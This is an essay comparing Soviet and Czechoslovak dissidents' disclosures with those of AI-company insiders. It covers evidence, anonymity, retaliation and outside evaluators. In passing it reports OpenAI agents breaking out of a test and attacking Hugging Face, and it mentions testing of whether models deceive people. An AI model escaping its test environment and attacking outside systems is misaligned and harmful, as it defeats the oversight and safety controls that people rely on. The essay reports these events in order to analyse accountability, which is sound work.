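The visit started an argument in the *British Medical Journal*. John Wing, a London specialist in schizophrenia, wrote in March 1974 that he would not diagnose any mental disorder in people whose only symptom was support for an alternative to Marxism. But he thought Soviet doctors, unlike British ones, had to decide whether a patient was responsible for an act that could send him to a labour camp. Georgi Morozov, the Serbsky Institute's director, replied that Soviet and Western ideas of schizophrenia were similar. If so, the Soviet doctors had to defend their diagnoses by their Western critics' standards.

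Von Baeyer then turned from the concept to Grigorenko's case. The Soviet doctors had treated the general's ideas for reform as pathological. Von Baeyer answered that they were not "absurd, bizarre, or egocentric", as the ideas of somebody with paranoid schizophrenia would be. Psychiatrists could therefore agree that Grigorenko did not meet any reasonable definition of the illness, even if they disagreed about which definition was right.

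### The vote in Honolulu

By 1976 several former patients had emigrated and were telling Western audiences about the hospitals. A Soviet memorandum from that September, in the Bukovsky Archive's *Abuse of psychiatry, Western response* (2017), put the words "living eyewitnesses" in quotation marks and dismissed the accounts of Gorbanevskaya, Plyushch, Viktor Fainberg and others as "dirty fabrications". The memorandum relied on their reputation as enemies of the Soviet Union. Official diagnoses were harder to attack this way than testimony, since nobody could call a Serbsky psychiatrist a known anti-Soviet.

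The association met again in Honolulu in 1977. Sidney Bloch, a psychiatrist working in Britain, warned that several Western countries might leave if the association did not condemn the abuse, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviet torture row may split doctors*. A British resolution condemning it passed by 90 votes to 88. Time's *Censuring The Soviets* reports that only 19 of the 58 voting societies supported the resolution. It could still pass because some societies had more votes than others. The Polish and Romanian delegates stayed away from the vote, according to Psychiatric News, and two more votes against would have produced a tie.

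According to Time, the most effective Soviet argument was that nobody could question a diagnosis without examining the patient or the records. Just before the vote, the Soviet delegation gave psychiatric records of dissidents to the other delegates but not to the press. The association's president, Howard Rome, thought this unexpected move helped make the vote close. The delegates can hardly have had time to study the records properly.

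The argument was weak against the Sheffield psychiatrists, who had studied the official reports on the six people they wrote about. It had more force against the resolution. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Soviet Psychiatry* quotes the resolution as condemning "the systematic abuse of psychiatry for political purposes", and six bad diagnoses do not establish that abuse was systematic. The delegates also voted for an international committee to investigate abuse, and adopted a code of ethics that forbade such abuse without mentioning the Soviet Union.

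The Soviet delegation blamed the organisers in its report, which appears in the Bukovsky Archive's *World Psychiatric Congress* (2017). It complained that American psychiatrists had controlled the preparations and that leaflets attacking Soviet psychiatry filled the building. A vote of 90 to 88 could not disprove these complaints. The critics still had too few cases in which an independent psychiatrist had met the patient.

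### Examining people before the next arrest

In January 1977 Alexander Podrabinek and other Moscow dissidents set up the Working Commission to Investigate the Use of Psychiatry for Political Purposes, an offshoot of the Moscow Helsinki Group. It had five public members and several anonymous ones, including psychiatrists. Over four years it documented more than 400 cases in more than 1,500 pages. It sent its bulletins to Soviet officials as well as to the West, and asked the officials to point out any mistakes.

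The Commission had a consulting psychiatrist, first Alexander Voloshanovich and then, after he had to emigrate in February 1980, Anatoly Koryagin from Kharkov. They examined people who had been in psychiatric hospitals or feared they soon would be. If the authorities later committed somebody whom Koryagin had found healthy, the Commission already had a report to set against the hospital's. Koryagin could not have tailored his report to answer the hospital's diagnosis, because he had written it first. A sceptic might have suspected a friendly doctor of doing so in a report written after the arrest. A few foreign psychiatrists also examined people, including Gery Low-Beer from Britain and Harald Blomberg from Sweden.

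Between 1977 and 1981 the consultants examined more than fifty people. The authorities arrested the Commission's members or forced them to emigrate. Koryagin, who had written about the abuse for *The Lancet*, received seven years in a camp and five of exile. The Commission ended in July 1981, when a court sentenced its last free member, Feliks Serebrov.

Emigrants provided further cases. After Grigorenko reached the United States in late 1977, American psychiatrists examined him and found no mental illness. One such result proves little, since a Soviet doctor could reply that the illness had passed or the treatment had worked. But as more former patients turned out to be healthy, it became harder to believe that all of them had recovered. Kosenko and Steger list these examinations among the reasons Western psychiatrists were finally persuaded, along with the growing number of documented cases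 and the Soviet psychiatrists' failure to deal with the matter jointly.

The Soviet psychiatric society withdrew from the World Psychiatric Association in 1983 and returned six years later on conditions, according to *Ending political abuse of psychiatry*, though Kosenko and Steger date the withdrawal to 1982. American psychiatrists later reported on Soviet psychiatry and recommended international diagnostic criteria, lawyers for people facing commitment and stronger reviews. The Soviet side disputed some of the conclusions but called the report "valuable and useful", according to Psychiatric News' *Soviets Gets APA, WPA Scrutiny Over Abuse of Psychiatry*.

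Some patients benefited much sooner. Gorbanevskaya left hospital in February 1972 and Fainberg in November 1973. A participant, in an account published by Soviet History Lessons, credits Bukovsky's dossier and says the authorities became much less likely to declare a dissident insane if the case might attract publicity. The timing is consistent with this, but the account gives no figures and concerns the people most likely to be well known abroad. The dossier may have helped an unknown worker such as Klebanov less. He was back in a psychiatric hospital in 1978.

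The Soviet withdrawal came twelve years after Bukovsky's letter. An AI company may release several models in a year, so an expert verdict that took just over a year could come too late to affect the release it concerned.

### Nuclear accidents and pollution in Czechoslovakia

Charter 77 dealt with dangers closer to those of an industrial company. Two workers died in an accident in January 1976 at Czechoslovakia's first nuclear power station, at Jaslovské Bohunice in Slovakia. Another accident, in February 1977, damaged the reactor so badly that it never ran again. After a discussion in 1978, Charter 77's signatories hoped to draw more people with expert knowledge into their work. Charter 77's document no. 22, which followed that discussion, was about nuclear power and its accidents.

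The Charter's writers badly needed help from people with technical knowledge. Skilling's introduction to the collection by the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe explains that they could not use libraries or research institutes and were often under police surveillance. A banned writer with a copy of the constitution could show that the police had broken it, but could not work out alone what had gone wrong inside a reactor. The commission's foreword lists the safe operation of nuclear power stations among the concerns for which Czechoslovak citizens faced harassment and prison. Punishing the writers did not refute what they had written about reactors, but it could discourage engineers from helping them in future.

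In 1983 Charter 77 published a report on the state of the environment that scientists connected with the Czechoslovak Academy of Sciences had written for the government. The report described serious damage to the country's air, water and forests, and the government had not published it. Charter 77's signatories did not have to judge the pollution themselves or persuade anybody that they were competent to, because the state's own scientists had already assessed it at the government's request.

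An employee of an AI company may be able to do the same. If the company's safety team has written a memo saying that the safeguards are inadequate, the memo contains both the test results and an expert judgement of them, and the company cannot easily call the team unqualified. The memo would still need supporting testimony if, for instance, the company replied that it had strengthened the safeguards since the memo was written.

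### What AI insiders have disclosed

Few of the best-known disclosures by AI insiders contain all three kinds of evidence. A parent could understand Meta's internal policy on "sensual" chatbot conversations with children, and such disclosures need little expert judgement. Warnings about catastrophic risk usually need a great deal, and insiders have mostly offered their own judgement.

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Leike had led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, so his opinion deserved attention. But the statement contained nothing outsiders could check. Soon afterwards, Platformer published an article titled *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

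OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to the team that Leike helped to lead. Almost two years after Leike's statement, the *New Yorker* reported in 2026, according to Tech Brew, that the team had received about 1% to 2%. This is much better evidence than Leike's sentence, because anyone can compare the two figures, and OpenAI has the records to refute the lower one if it is false. The report does not show how much computing power would have been enough.

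Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist who resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, objected to advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI had said that it would label the advertisements and that they would not influence the chatbot's answers. Hitzig expected the company to abandon such promises because it was building "strong incentives to override its own rules", according to Tech Brew (2026). Nobody could verify her prediction when she made it, but outsiders can check without her help whether ChatGPT's answers start to favour advertisers.

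David Robinson was better placed than almost anyone to judge OpenAI's safety work, having helped to draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches in his three and a half years there. On 3 October 2026 *The Atlantic* published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) quotes his view that AI companies are not being "nearly careful enough". OpenAI releases systems and strengthens the safeguards when problems emerge, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Robinson argued that this guarantees occasional failures, and that they grow as the systems become more capable.

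An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. OpenAI also said it was tightening security in its research systems, improving live monitoring of its models and working more with outside testers, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

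Each side could point to a public event, but neither event settles the dispute. Robinson cited OpenAI's failure to stop its agents from breaking out of a test and attacking Hugging Face, but even a careful company can have an accident. In OpenAI's favour, it had shelved the launch of a new version of Astra that same week after the model failed the company's own safety tests, though a careless company can also notice when a model fails badly. Outsiders would need to know how OpenAI handled the doubtful cases, which Robinson presumably saw across 12 launches.

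The passages of the essay quoted in the press are mostly his judgements, supported by his experience. They would have been easier to test if he had said, for each launch, how many days the testers had, what warnings they raised and what managers did about them. He may have had good reasons not to, such as a duty to protect trade secrets or a wish to spare his former colleagues, whom he described as smart people who try to make good choices. Gluzman had less to disclose because he criticised one diagnosis of one man. Another psychiatrist could go through his argument step by step.

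Robinson's essay suggests that people from other industries could help. He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote. An aviation or nuclear safety inspector who knows nothing about language models may still be able to tell whether a safety team has enough time, whether it can stop a launch, and whether anyone has ever let it do so. Such an inspector might be a better judge of Robinson's complaint about OpenAI's culture than another AI researcher.

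### Who could examine the models?

The psychiatrists in Sheffield were useful because they had the right expertise, did not work for the Soviet state and could publish what they thought. But they could not see the patients. Outside AI experts are in a better position once a company has released a model, because they can use it and try to get round its safeguards. They cannot do this with a model that only the company's staff can use, like the unreleased model that worries the employee in Bullock and Arnold's example.

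Non-profit evaluators have begun to gain access to AI companies. *AI 183 pre post mortem* reports that when OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published partial outside analyses of it. Outside readers can be valuable even when a company is fairly open. *AI 185 preference cascade* reports that OpenAI had decided not to disclose an earlier "Wiki Incident", which changed how the timeline looked. Reviewers who see only the files a company has chosen may miss such an event, so it matters whether they can search for themselves.

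Anthropic went further in October 2026, when *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people; Transluce, which builds tools for understanding how models behave; and Goodfire, which studies their internal workings. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

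These arrangements are much better than the visit to the Serbsky Institute. The visiting psychiatrists had one day, saw six sets of records and came to no clear conclusion. An assessor who stays for months can ask for a second log when the first looks odd. If the company falsely announces that the assessors have approved a model, the assessors can correct it in public.

How independent the assessors are will depend on details such as the rules for redaction and delay. Redaction is reasonable when a report explains how to defeat a safeguard, but a company could also classify an embarrassing result as confidential. Assessors could guard against this by stating in every report whether the redactions removed anything that affects the conclusions. Delaying publication by a month might give a company time to repair a dangerous fault, but if the company released the model during that month, the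 public would start using it before they could read the warning.

Limiting what an assessor examines can make even an accurate report misleading. If an assessor's agreement covers deception but not cyberattacks, the company could quote an accurate, favourable report on deception while releasing a model with weak safeguards against cyberattacks. OpenAI's four assessors have different specialities, so readers should not treat their findings as four opinions on the same question. Assessors should list in each report what they asked to see and did not get.

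Assessors also put their own work at risk when they criticize. Western psychiatrists knew that condemning the Soviet psychiatric society would end their joint research, and AI evaluators who depend on access to frontier models know that a company may not renew their agreement. Bank examiners face less of this pressure because the law gives them access. METR's work with two competing companies may help, since it could continue if one ended the relationship, though a reputation for harsh reports could lead both to do so.

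Assessors could be particularly useful to employees if the agreements let staff approach them in confidence. An employee could then tell METR which test to look at without copying the log or taking anything out of the building. METR could read the log, interview the testers and run the model itself. It would then have the document, the testimony and much of the judgement, and specialists in the threatened industry could supply the rest of the judgement.

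The employee should put the question as narrowly as Bukovsky did and ask whether the test results support the company's published statement about its safeguards. An assessor with the log and access to the model might be able to answer that in a few days, and would not need to settle how dangerous AI is. Experts disagree about that, as psychiatrists disagreed about schizophrenia, so asking whether a model is dangerous invites an argument that may not end before the launch.

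## Signing, anonymity and retaliation

An employee who takes a concern to an assessor, a journalist or a regulator must decide whether to give their name. If the employee signs, readers can check that the employee worked at the company and could have seen the events. They can also ask follow-up questions and find out whether the employee has a grudge. Signing also risks retaliation, so it is some evidence that the employee believes the claim. Anonymity protects the source from punishment, but readers must then trust whoever published the claim or find independent evidence.

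Anonymity weakens some kinds of evidence more than others. The employee who passed on Meta's chatbot policy lost little credibility by staying anonymous, because Meta confirmed that the document existed. An unsigned opinion that a model is dangerous is far less credible, because readers can't tell whether the writer is an expert.

### The Chronicle's unnamed editors

The Chronicle's editors did not print their names or set up a formal editorial board because, Brown explains, they feared the dangers they were documenting. They kept the secret even from friends. Vera Chalidze, who read and retyped the bulletin in her twenties, knew Gorbanevskaya personally but did not know that she edited it.

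Readers could believe an unsigned bulletin partly because it named so many other people. If a report gave the defendant, the court and the date, a sceptic who knew the family could check with them. The Chronicle also came out dozens of times and corrected its mistakes, so it earned a reputation that did not depend on any one person. An AI employee who makes a single anonymous disclosure has no such record, but a journalist who has built one by handling many disclosures can vouch for the employee.

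Some Soviet editors did sign their journals. Vladimir Osipov, who had already been in prison for reading poetry aloud beside a Moscow statue, put his name on the front page of the first nine issues of *Veche* between 1971 and 1974. He ended up in a labour camp, but so did several people who had edited the Chronicle in secret.

Gorbanevskaya edited the Chronicle in secret but stated her opinions publicly. In August 1968 she took her three-month-old son to a demonstration on Red Square against the invasion of Czechoslovakia, then described it in an open letter to the foreign press. The KGB therefore had a reason to watch her regardless of what it knew about the Chronicle. It arrested her in December 1969, and the following year a court committed her to a psychiatric hospital in Kazan. The diagnosis of mental illness gave people a reason to disbelieve her, whereas a camp sentence might have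 made her look brave. Martin Dewhirst, a Glasgow University lecturer who prepared the Chronicle for broadcast on Radio Liberty, told Brown that the diagnosis was also a threat to everyone else working on samizdat.

### Threats against other people

In 1972 the KGB arrested Pyotr Yakir and Viktor Krasin, who both contributed to the Chronicle. According to Dewhirst, the KGB threatened them with the death penalty and they broke down. They gave evidence against other dissidents, pleaded guilty at their trial in August 1973 and recanted in front of foreign journalists. Dewhirst thinks the affair almost ended the dissident movement.

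The Chronicle stopped appearing in the autumn of 1972 and resumed about a year and a half later. The editors explained in issue 28 that the KGB had repeatedly threatened to make arrests after every new issue. The KGB might arrest anyone it suspected of producing or passing on any issue, new or old.

This put pressure on people who were otherwise hard to frighten. A threat of seven years in a camp would not stop an editor who had already accepted that risk. But if the KGB said it would arrest a friend who had once retyped an old issue, her courage would not help, because she could not accept the punishment on the friend's behalf. She might stop publishing out of decency, and the KGB would get what it wanted without arresting anybody.

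The editors eventually decided that staying silent would support a policy of hostage-taking. Their argument was good, because a threat that stopped the Chronicle would probably have been used next against other groups. But the friend in the example might have disagreed, and the editors could not realistically ask everyone who had handled a copy.

On 7 May 1974, Kovalyov, the programmer Tatyana Velikanova and the linguist Tatyana Khodorovich publicly took responsibility for circulating the Chronicle and handed issues 28, 29 and 30 to foreign correspondents. They said the Chronicle was neither illegal nor slanderous, so they had a duty to make its information as widely available as possible. This belief gave them less reason to hide. They may also have hoped to protect others by giving the KGB three people to blame and less excuse to arrest anyone else.

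The signatories accepted responsibility only for distribution. They did not identify the authors, typists or sources, and Kovalyov still refused to discuss authorship at his trial. Journalists had three named people to question, while a prisoner who had smuggled out a letter could remain anonymous.

The KGB arrested Kovalyov less than eight months later, on 27 December 1974. Khodorovich emigrated under pressure in November 1977. Velikanova stayed free until 1 November 1979, and prosecutors then blamed her for 25 issues. According to the Chronicle's *Velikanova Trial, August 1980, Part 1* (1980), the 12 volumes of her case included extracts from the cases of Yakir, Krasin and Kovalyov. One witness, Veniamin Kozharinov, had copied texts for Krasin until 1970. He could not remember whether he had seen Velikanova at another dissident's home more than ten years earlier, but he would not take back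 what he had told investigators.

Velikanova refused to take part in the trial. In a written statement she accepted that an impartial study of the Chronicle would find "no small number of mistakes", but argued that the investigators had carefully avoided conducting such a study. The court sentenced her to a labour camp followed by five years of exile, and she was not freed until 1987.

Her openness did not protect everyone around her. Investigators searched one acquaintance's home and noted in the file that they had found grounds to prosecute that person and three others for anti-Soviet agitation.

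### Charter 77's public names

Charter 77's signatories published their names from the start. The three spokespersons they appointed were the philosopher Jan Patočka, Havel, and Jiří Hájek, who had been foreign minister in 1968. The spokespersons' signatures certified that a document came from the Charter. The police jailed Havel within two weeks of the declaration's date. Patočka, who was 69, died that March after long interrogations.

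Charter 77 usually replaced its spokespersons after about a year, which spread the danger and made it harder for the police to stop the Charter by arresting its leaders. The Chronicle also found new editors after arrests, but they had to take over in secret. Charter 77 could announce a successor, so readers would know whose signature to look for.

Public names also helped VONS to collect information, because citizens could report a case in person only if they knew whom to visit.

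People who signed often lost their jobs. The party leadership had decided not to prosecute anyone just for signing, but the state controlled nearly all employment and could punish signatories through their employers. Academics and journalists became stokers, cleaners and night watchmen. They could not live on savings or help from friends instead, because people without regular work risked prosecution for "parasitism", the charge Soviet prosecutors had used against Brodsky.

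The authorities also threatened signatories' families. The Charter declaration had complained that universities turned applicants away because of their parents' views. A parent might be willing to sign and end up working in a boiler room, but had to consider whether a daughter would be willing to give up university. The KGB had put the same kind of pressure on the Chronicle's editors, although the daughter would lose much less than someone sent to a camp.

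Signatories who did further work faced prison. On 29 May 1979 the police detained ten members of VONS, including two of the Charter's three spokespersons at the time, Benda and the journalist Jiří Dienstbier. On 22 and 23 October a Prague court tried six of the ten for subversion because of the communiqués they had prepared and sent abroad. It gave Petr Uhl five years in prison, Havel four and a half, and Benda four. Dienstbier and another journalist, Otta Bednářová, each received three years. The psychologist Dana Němcová received a two-year suspended sentence. The authorities held the other four until December without trying them.

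The remaining members issued the communiqué about Albert Černý less than six weeks after the trial. VONS survived because enough people were willing to sign its work after seeing what had happened to Havel and Uhl. By the end of Communist rule, about 1,900 people in a country of 15 million had signed the Charter. Most Czechs and Slovaks who agreed with it presumably decided that signing was too risky.

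### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, six of them anonymously. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had risked his OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement, organised the letter with Daniel Ziegler, another former employee. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group without charge.

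The signatories warned of dangers ranging from misinformation to human extinction. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". According to AIWI, they asked companies to create anonymous reporting processes, support open criticism, stop enforcing agreements that prevent it, and not retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks.

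All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous. Of the seven named people, only Neel Nanda still worked for one of the companies, Google DeepMind. People therefore seem to have withheld their names when they had the most to lose. The other two anonymous signatories had left OpenAI, but former employees could still have equity to protect or want work elsewhere in the industry.

The mix of named and anonymous signatories suited the letter. In the text VentureBeat reprinted, they called themselves "current and former employees at frontier AI companies", and readers could confirm this for the seven who were named, which lent some credibility to the other six. The anonymity did little harm because the letter did not rest on a particular test result or internal document. If the four OpenAI employees had alleged that managers hid a specific result, readers would have needed to know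 how the employees knew about it.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline could protect an employee who reported a concern internally, but it did not grant the requested freedom to warn the public.

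Signing does not seem to have ruined the careers of the named signatories. Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and Ziegler and William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, now work at Anthropic. This is encouraging, but they were well qualified in a field short of qualified people, and most had left the company they criticised. Their experience is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened to the four OpenAI employees if they had signed by name.

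### Dismissals at OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its safety team, two months before the letter. He says he wrote a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies, shared it with board members after a major security incident, and received an official warning from HR. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi relays Aschenbrenner's claim that OpenAI later told him it was firing him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo.

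Press reports at the time said OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner for leaking information. He replied that the supposed leak was a document about safety planning that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure, and disputed his description of its security.

The two accounts disagree about the memo, but both could be right about the document he shared. OpenAI might have sincerely objected to his sending that document out and also been more willing to fire him because his memo had embarrassed managers in front of the board. The memo would then have been one cause of the dismissal, though not the official reason.

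In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president whose team writes the rules for how people may use its products. She had told colleagues that she opposed a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Futurism, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She called the accusation "absolutely false". OpenAI denied that her leaving had anything to do with the concerns she had raised.

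OpenAI's next dispute of this kind was over contact with outside evaluators. Around the start of October 2026, it dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak said the company objected, verbally, not in writing, to how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Wang said it accused her of opening an executive's email. She explained that she had received access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it did not. Balesni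 believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. All three also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's latest model to the press.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not publish details of the violations.

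Later that month, OpenAI was reported to have checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. The researchers maintained that they had never shared confidential information outside the company. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

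Disappearing messages are consistent with both accounts, because researchers might use them either to destroy evidence that they passed on secrets or to keep a manager from misreading an innocent conversation. Once the messages are gone, neither side can prove what the researchers wrote.

The three researchers worried that OpenAI might use the affair to justify ending its work with METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month. They also wrote that current employees were now "afraid to speak". Even if OpenAI dismissed the three for good reasons, an embedded assessor will learn less if staff think that talking to the assessor could get them fired. OpenAI could reduce this fear by telling employees exactly which kinds of contact it allows.

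In a similar dispute, engineer Devin Kim sued xAI in California in June 2026, alleging that the company had illegally fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim, who has yet to prove his claims, says that his efforts to put guardrails on the chatbot Grok made him a target for the company's leaders, as Dunya News' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) also reports.

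### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, discuss the Beiermeister case and argue that almost no one can prove such a firing was retaliation. They campaign for stronger protection, but the difficulty they describe is real. An employee can usually show that she complained and that the company then dismissed her. She must also show that her complaint helped cause the dismissal, and the company holds most of the evidence about her managers' reasons.

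The timing of a dismissal after someone raises a concern proves little about retaliation by itself, especially in a safety team, where raising concerns is part of the job. Suppose that 80 of a team's 100 members raise a concern during the year. If the company dismisses five members for unrelated reasons, about four of them will have raised one. A journalist could truthfully report that the company had fired four people who warned about safety. But if managers also dismissed a fifth critic out of revenge, that case would look much like the other four.

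A thorough search of safety researchers' phones and email may well find a genuine breach, because they handle secrets every day, talk to outsiders and use many systems. The company may then be telling the truth about the breach while concealing why it began the search.

A company must also be able to enforce its rules. If it could never dismiss someone who had raised a concern, an employee selling secrets could gain protection by sending a memo about safety. The company may also have good reasons for not explaining a dismissal in public, such as protecting the privacy of a colleague who complained of discrimination.

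The date the investigation began matters, because an inquiry that started before the employee complained is less likely to be retaliation for the complaint. It also matters how the company treated other people who did the same thing. If many employees at OpenAI used disappearing messages with outside researchers and kept their jobs, the company would need to explain why it treated these three differently. An employee who expects trouble should therefore keep a dated record of each concern and each reply, as far as the company's confidentiality rules allow.

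The Czechoslovak party leadership's decision to charge signatories only on other grounds was unusually direct evidence of motive. It is known because a secret police report survived the regime. An AI company's internal messages could be just as revealing, and a court can order the company to hand them over. But courts issue such orders only after somebody has sued, and many disputes end in private settlements.

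### Twenty readers of one memo

Anonymous sources avoid this problem only while the company cannot identify them. Suppose 20 people read a memo about a model's weak safeguards, and a newspaper reports its general conclusion. If the company knows nothing else, each of the 20 has a 5% chance of being the source. If the newspaper then adds a detail from a meeting that only four of them attended, the chance for each of those four rises to 25%.

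A second detail can narrow the suspects to one person. Suppose that five of the 20 readers knew it, including the source. If the other four were a random selection of the remaining 19, there is a 47% chance that none of them attended the meeting, which would leave the source as the only person who knew both details. A source who checks each detail separately may miss this danger, because neither identifies anyone by itself.

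Managers seldom suspect everyone equally. If details of a four-person meeting reached a newspaper, and one of the four had complained about safeguards the week before, managers would look at that person first. They could also check who had opened a leaked memo, or give each reader a slightly different version and see which wording was published. Anonymous calls to an internal hotline carry the same risk, because the caller may describe something that only four people know.

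The journalist should therefore ask how many people knew each detail, and how many knew all of them together. The journalist could leave out the date of the meeting if it adds nothing to the story. Leaving out the fact that a manager told the testers to stop early would protect the source, but it would also remove the strongest part of the claim. It may be better to get that fact from a document that many more people have read.

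When one of four people at a meeting talks to a newspaper, the other three also come under suspicion. A source may be willing to lose their own job but not to let a colleague lose theirs. The Chronicle's editors faced a much worse form of this problem. In both cases, confessing can end the danger to others, so a source has good reason to decide beforehand what to do if the company accuses someone else.

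### Prison, pay and signing together

An AI company cannot imprison its critics, so a sensible person may be willing to risk more. A court can order an employer to repay lost salary, and a fund can support somebody looking for work, but nobody could give Velikanova back the years she spent in a camp and in exile. Havel could not act as a spokesman from his cell, while a dismissed researcher can speak to journalists the next day.

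Losing a job can still be serious. Equity may make up most of an employee's wealth, and a foreign researcher whose visa depends on the employer may have to leave the country. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a reputation for disclosing secrets could end a career in the field. Dismissal also cuts off access to evidence, so somebody who signs a warning about one model may never see the test results for the next.

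Signing as a group affects these risks differently in the two settings. When about 240 people signed the Charter, the police could interrogate nearly all of them, but putting them all on trial would have embarrassed the government abroad. The state could still pick out a few active people, as it did in the VONS trial. Signing together therefore made prison less likely for the average signatory but gave much less protection to the organisers. The signatories also could not threaten to stop working, since the state had already pushed many of them out of their professions and could easily replace them in manual jobs such as stoking boilers.

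AI researchers have more bargaining power than Soviet and Czechoslovak dissidents had, because their employers need them. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the CEO it had just dismissed. He was back within days. This showed that a company may be unable to punish its staff when nearly all of them act together. But the letter was not a safety warning, and many who signed it had a financial interest in Altman's return, so employees might be slower to sign something that could delay a profitable product.

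A warning about a specific test result would have far fewer possible signatories, because few people would know whether it was true. If 12 of the 20 people who read the memo signed a statement about it, the company would not need to look for a source. It could dismiss all 12, but it would lose most of the people who understood the problem and would have to explain why so many of them should not be believed. If only two were willing to sign, the company could easily replace them. They might do better to stay anonymous and let a former colleague or a journalist vouch for them, provided the company could not identify them through that person's messages.

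## Publication outside and its effect back inside

A journalist who vouches for an anonymous source also reaches far more people than the source could alone. Publishers and radio stations abroad gave Soviet and Czechoslovak dissidents a wider audience in the same way. Publishers could print texts that got out of the country, and stations could read them on the air to people at home who would never have seen the typescripts.

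### From Moscow to Munich and back

The Chronicle left Moscow as a typescript. American and Canadian diplomats helped get it out, but British diplomats did not, according to Chronicle of Current Events (2026), the bulletin's English-language website. The Americans and Canadians probably used the diplomatic bag, which customs officers had no right to open. Journalists carried other texts. The dissident Andrei Amalrik gave Sakharov's 1968 essay to Karel van het Reve, the Moscow correspondent of the Amsterdam newspaper *Het Parool*, which published it in early July. Hardly anybody noticed until the *New York Times* printed it on 22 July, as Corti recounts.

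Khronika Press in New York published the Chronicle in Russian without notes. Valery Chalidze founded the press in 1973 with Edward Kline, who owned a chain of department stores. The Soviet authorities had taken away Chalidze's citizenship while he was in Washington to lecture on human rights.

The English edition took longer. Peter Reddaway, a lecturer at the London School of Economics, translated and annotated the first eleven issues for his book *Uncensored Russia* (1972). He circulated the next four himself until Amnesty International agreed to publish the translations, with some of Kline's money. Reddaway still had to obtain each issue and write the notes, so the work slowed when he was busy with a book on Soviet psychiatric hospitals. Amnesty published no issues between January 1976 and 1978. Issue 43, dated December 1976, did not come out in English until 1979.

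The gap came at a bad time, because dissidents in Moscow, Ukraine and Lithuania were setting up groups to monitor compliance with the Helsinki agreement. A New York quarterly printed summaries of the missing issues, but how much it covered is unclear.

Some of the delay occurred in Moscow. Issue 62, which was 160 pages long, is dated July 1981, but a newsletter in Munich announced its release only in late February 1982.

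Radio Liberty, also in Munich, set up a unit for samizdat in 1968. Most of its material came as photocopies from Chalidze, Reddaway, Amnesty and others. Peter Dornan, who ran the unit, insisted that his staff verify each document, retype it and add notes. The Chronicle's editors had no comparable archive, but Dornan's staff could check documents against one of the largest collections of Soviet newspapers outside the USSR. If a typescript from Perm named a prosecutor, for example, they could look for the name in the local press. Dornan also kept a card index linking investigators, judges and camp guards to the people they had persecuted.

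The station's first regular samizdat programme, *Letters and Documents*, began in the autumn of 1968. Corti, who later headed the station's Russian service, writes that more people in the Soviet Union listened to samizdat than read it. He gives no audience figures, but the claim is plausible. Typed copies circulated almost entirely among educated people in the larger cities, while a radio could pick up the broadcasts in a remote village. Listening was also less dangerous than keeping a typescript at home. Even in Moscow, a young teacher, Mikhail Delone, relied on foreign radio because samizdat never seemed to reach him.

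### The Czechoslovak route

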